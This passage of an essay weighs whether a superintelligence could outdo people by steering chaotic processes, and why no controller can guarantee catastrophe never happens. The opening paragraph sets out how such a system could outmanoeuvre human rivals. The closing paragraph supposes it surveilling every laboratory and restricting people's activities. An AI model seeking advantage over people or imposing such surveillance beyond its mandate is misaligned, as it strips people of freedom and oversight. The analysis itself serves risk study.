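The possibility of steering events is a strong reply to the claim that a superintelligence couldn't far outperform people. In a contest, a superintelligence could favour situations it controls well, as pinball players do, and avoid many of the rest. It could also recover from mistakes. If it observed and acted a thousand times faster than its rivals, it could often correct a plan before they noticed anything had gone wrong. Rivals could still resist by hiding, acting at random or attacking its sensors, but it wouldn't have to defeat every attempt to come out ahead.

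Guaranteeing that a catastrophe never happens is much harder, because control has to work everywhere and all the time. Ott and colleagues found that rare, large disturbances can knock a system out of control even when the method usually works. The system then moves chaotically until it happens to come near the target again. For a metal ribbon this only means a wait, but after a catastrophe there may be no chance to resume control.

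Even a very reliable controller can fail over a long period. If it makes one correction an hour and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is about 58 percent. A backup controller would lower this risk, but by much less if the same faults could disable both.

A controller also can't steer a process that it hasn't noticed. Deflecting asteroids doesn't stop an undiscovered virus, and patching one software flaw may leave another open. To guard against secret attacks, a superintelligence might have to watch every laboratory and restrict what people do there. Many people would resist that, and whoever controlled such a system could misuse it.
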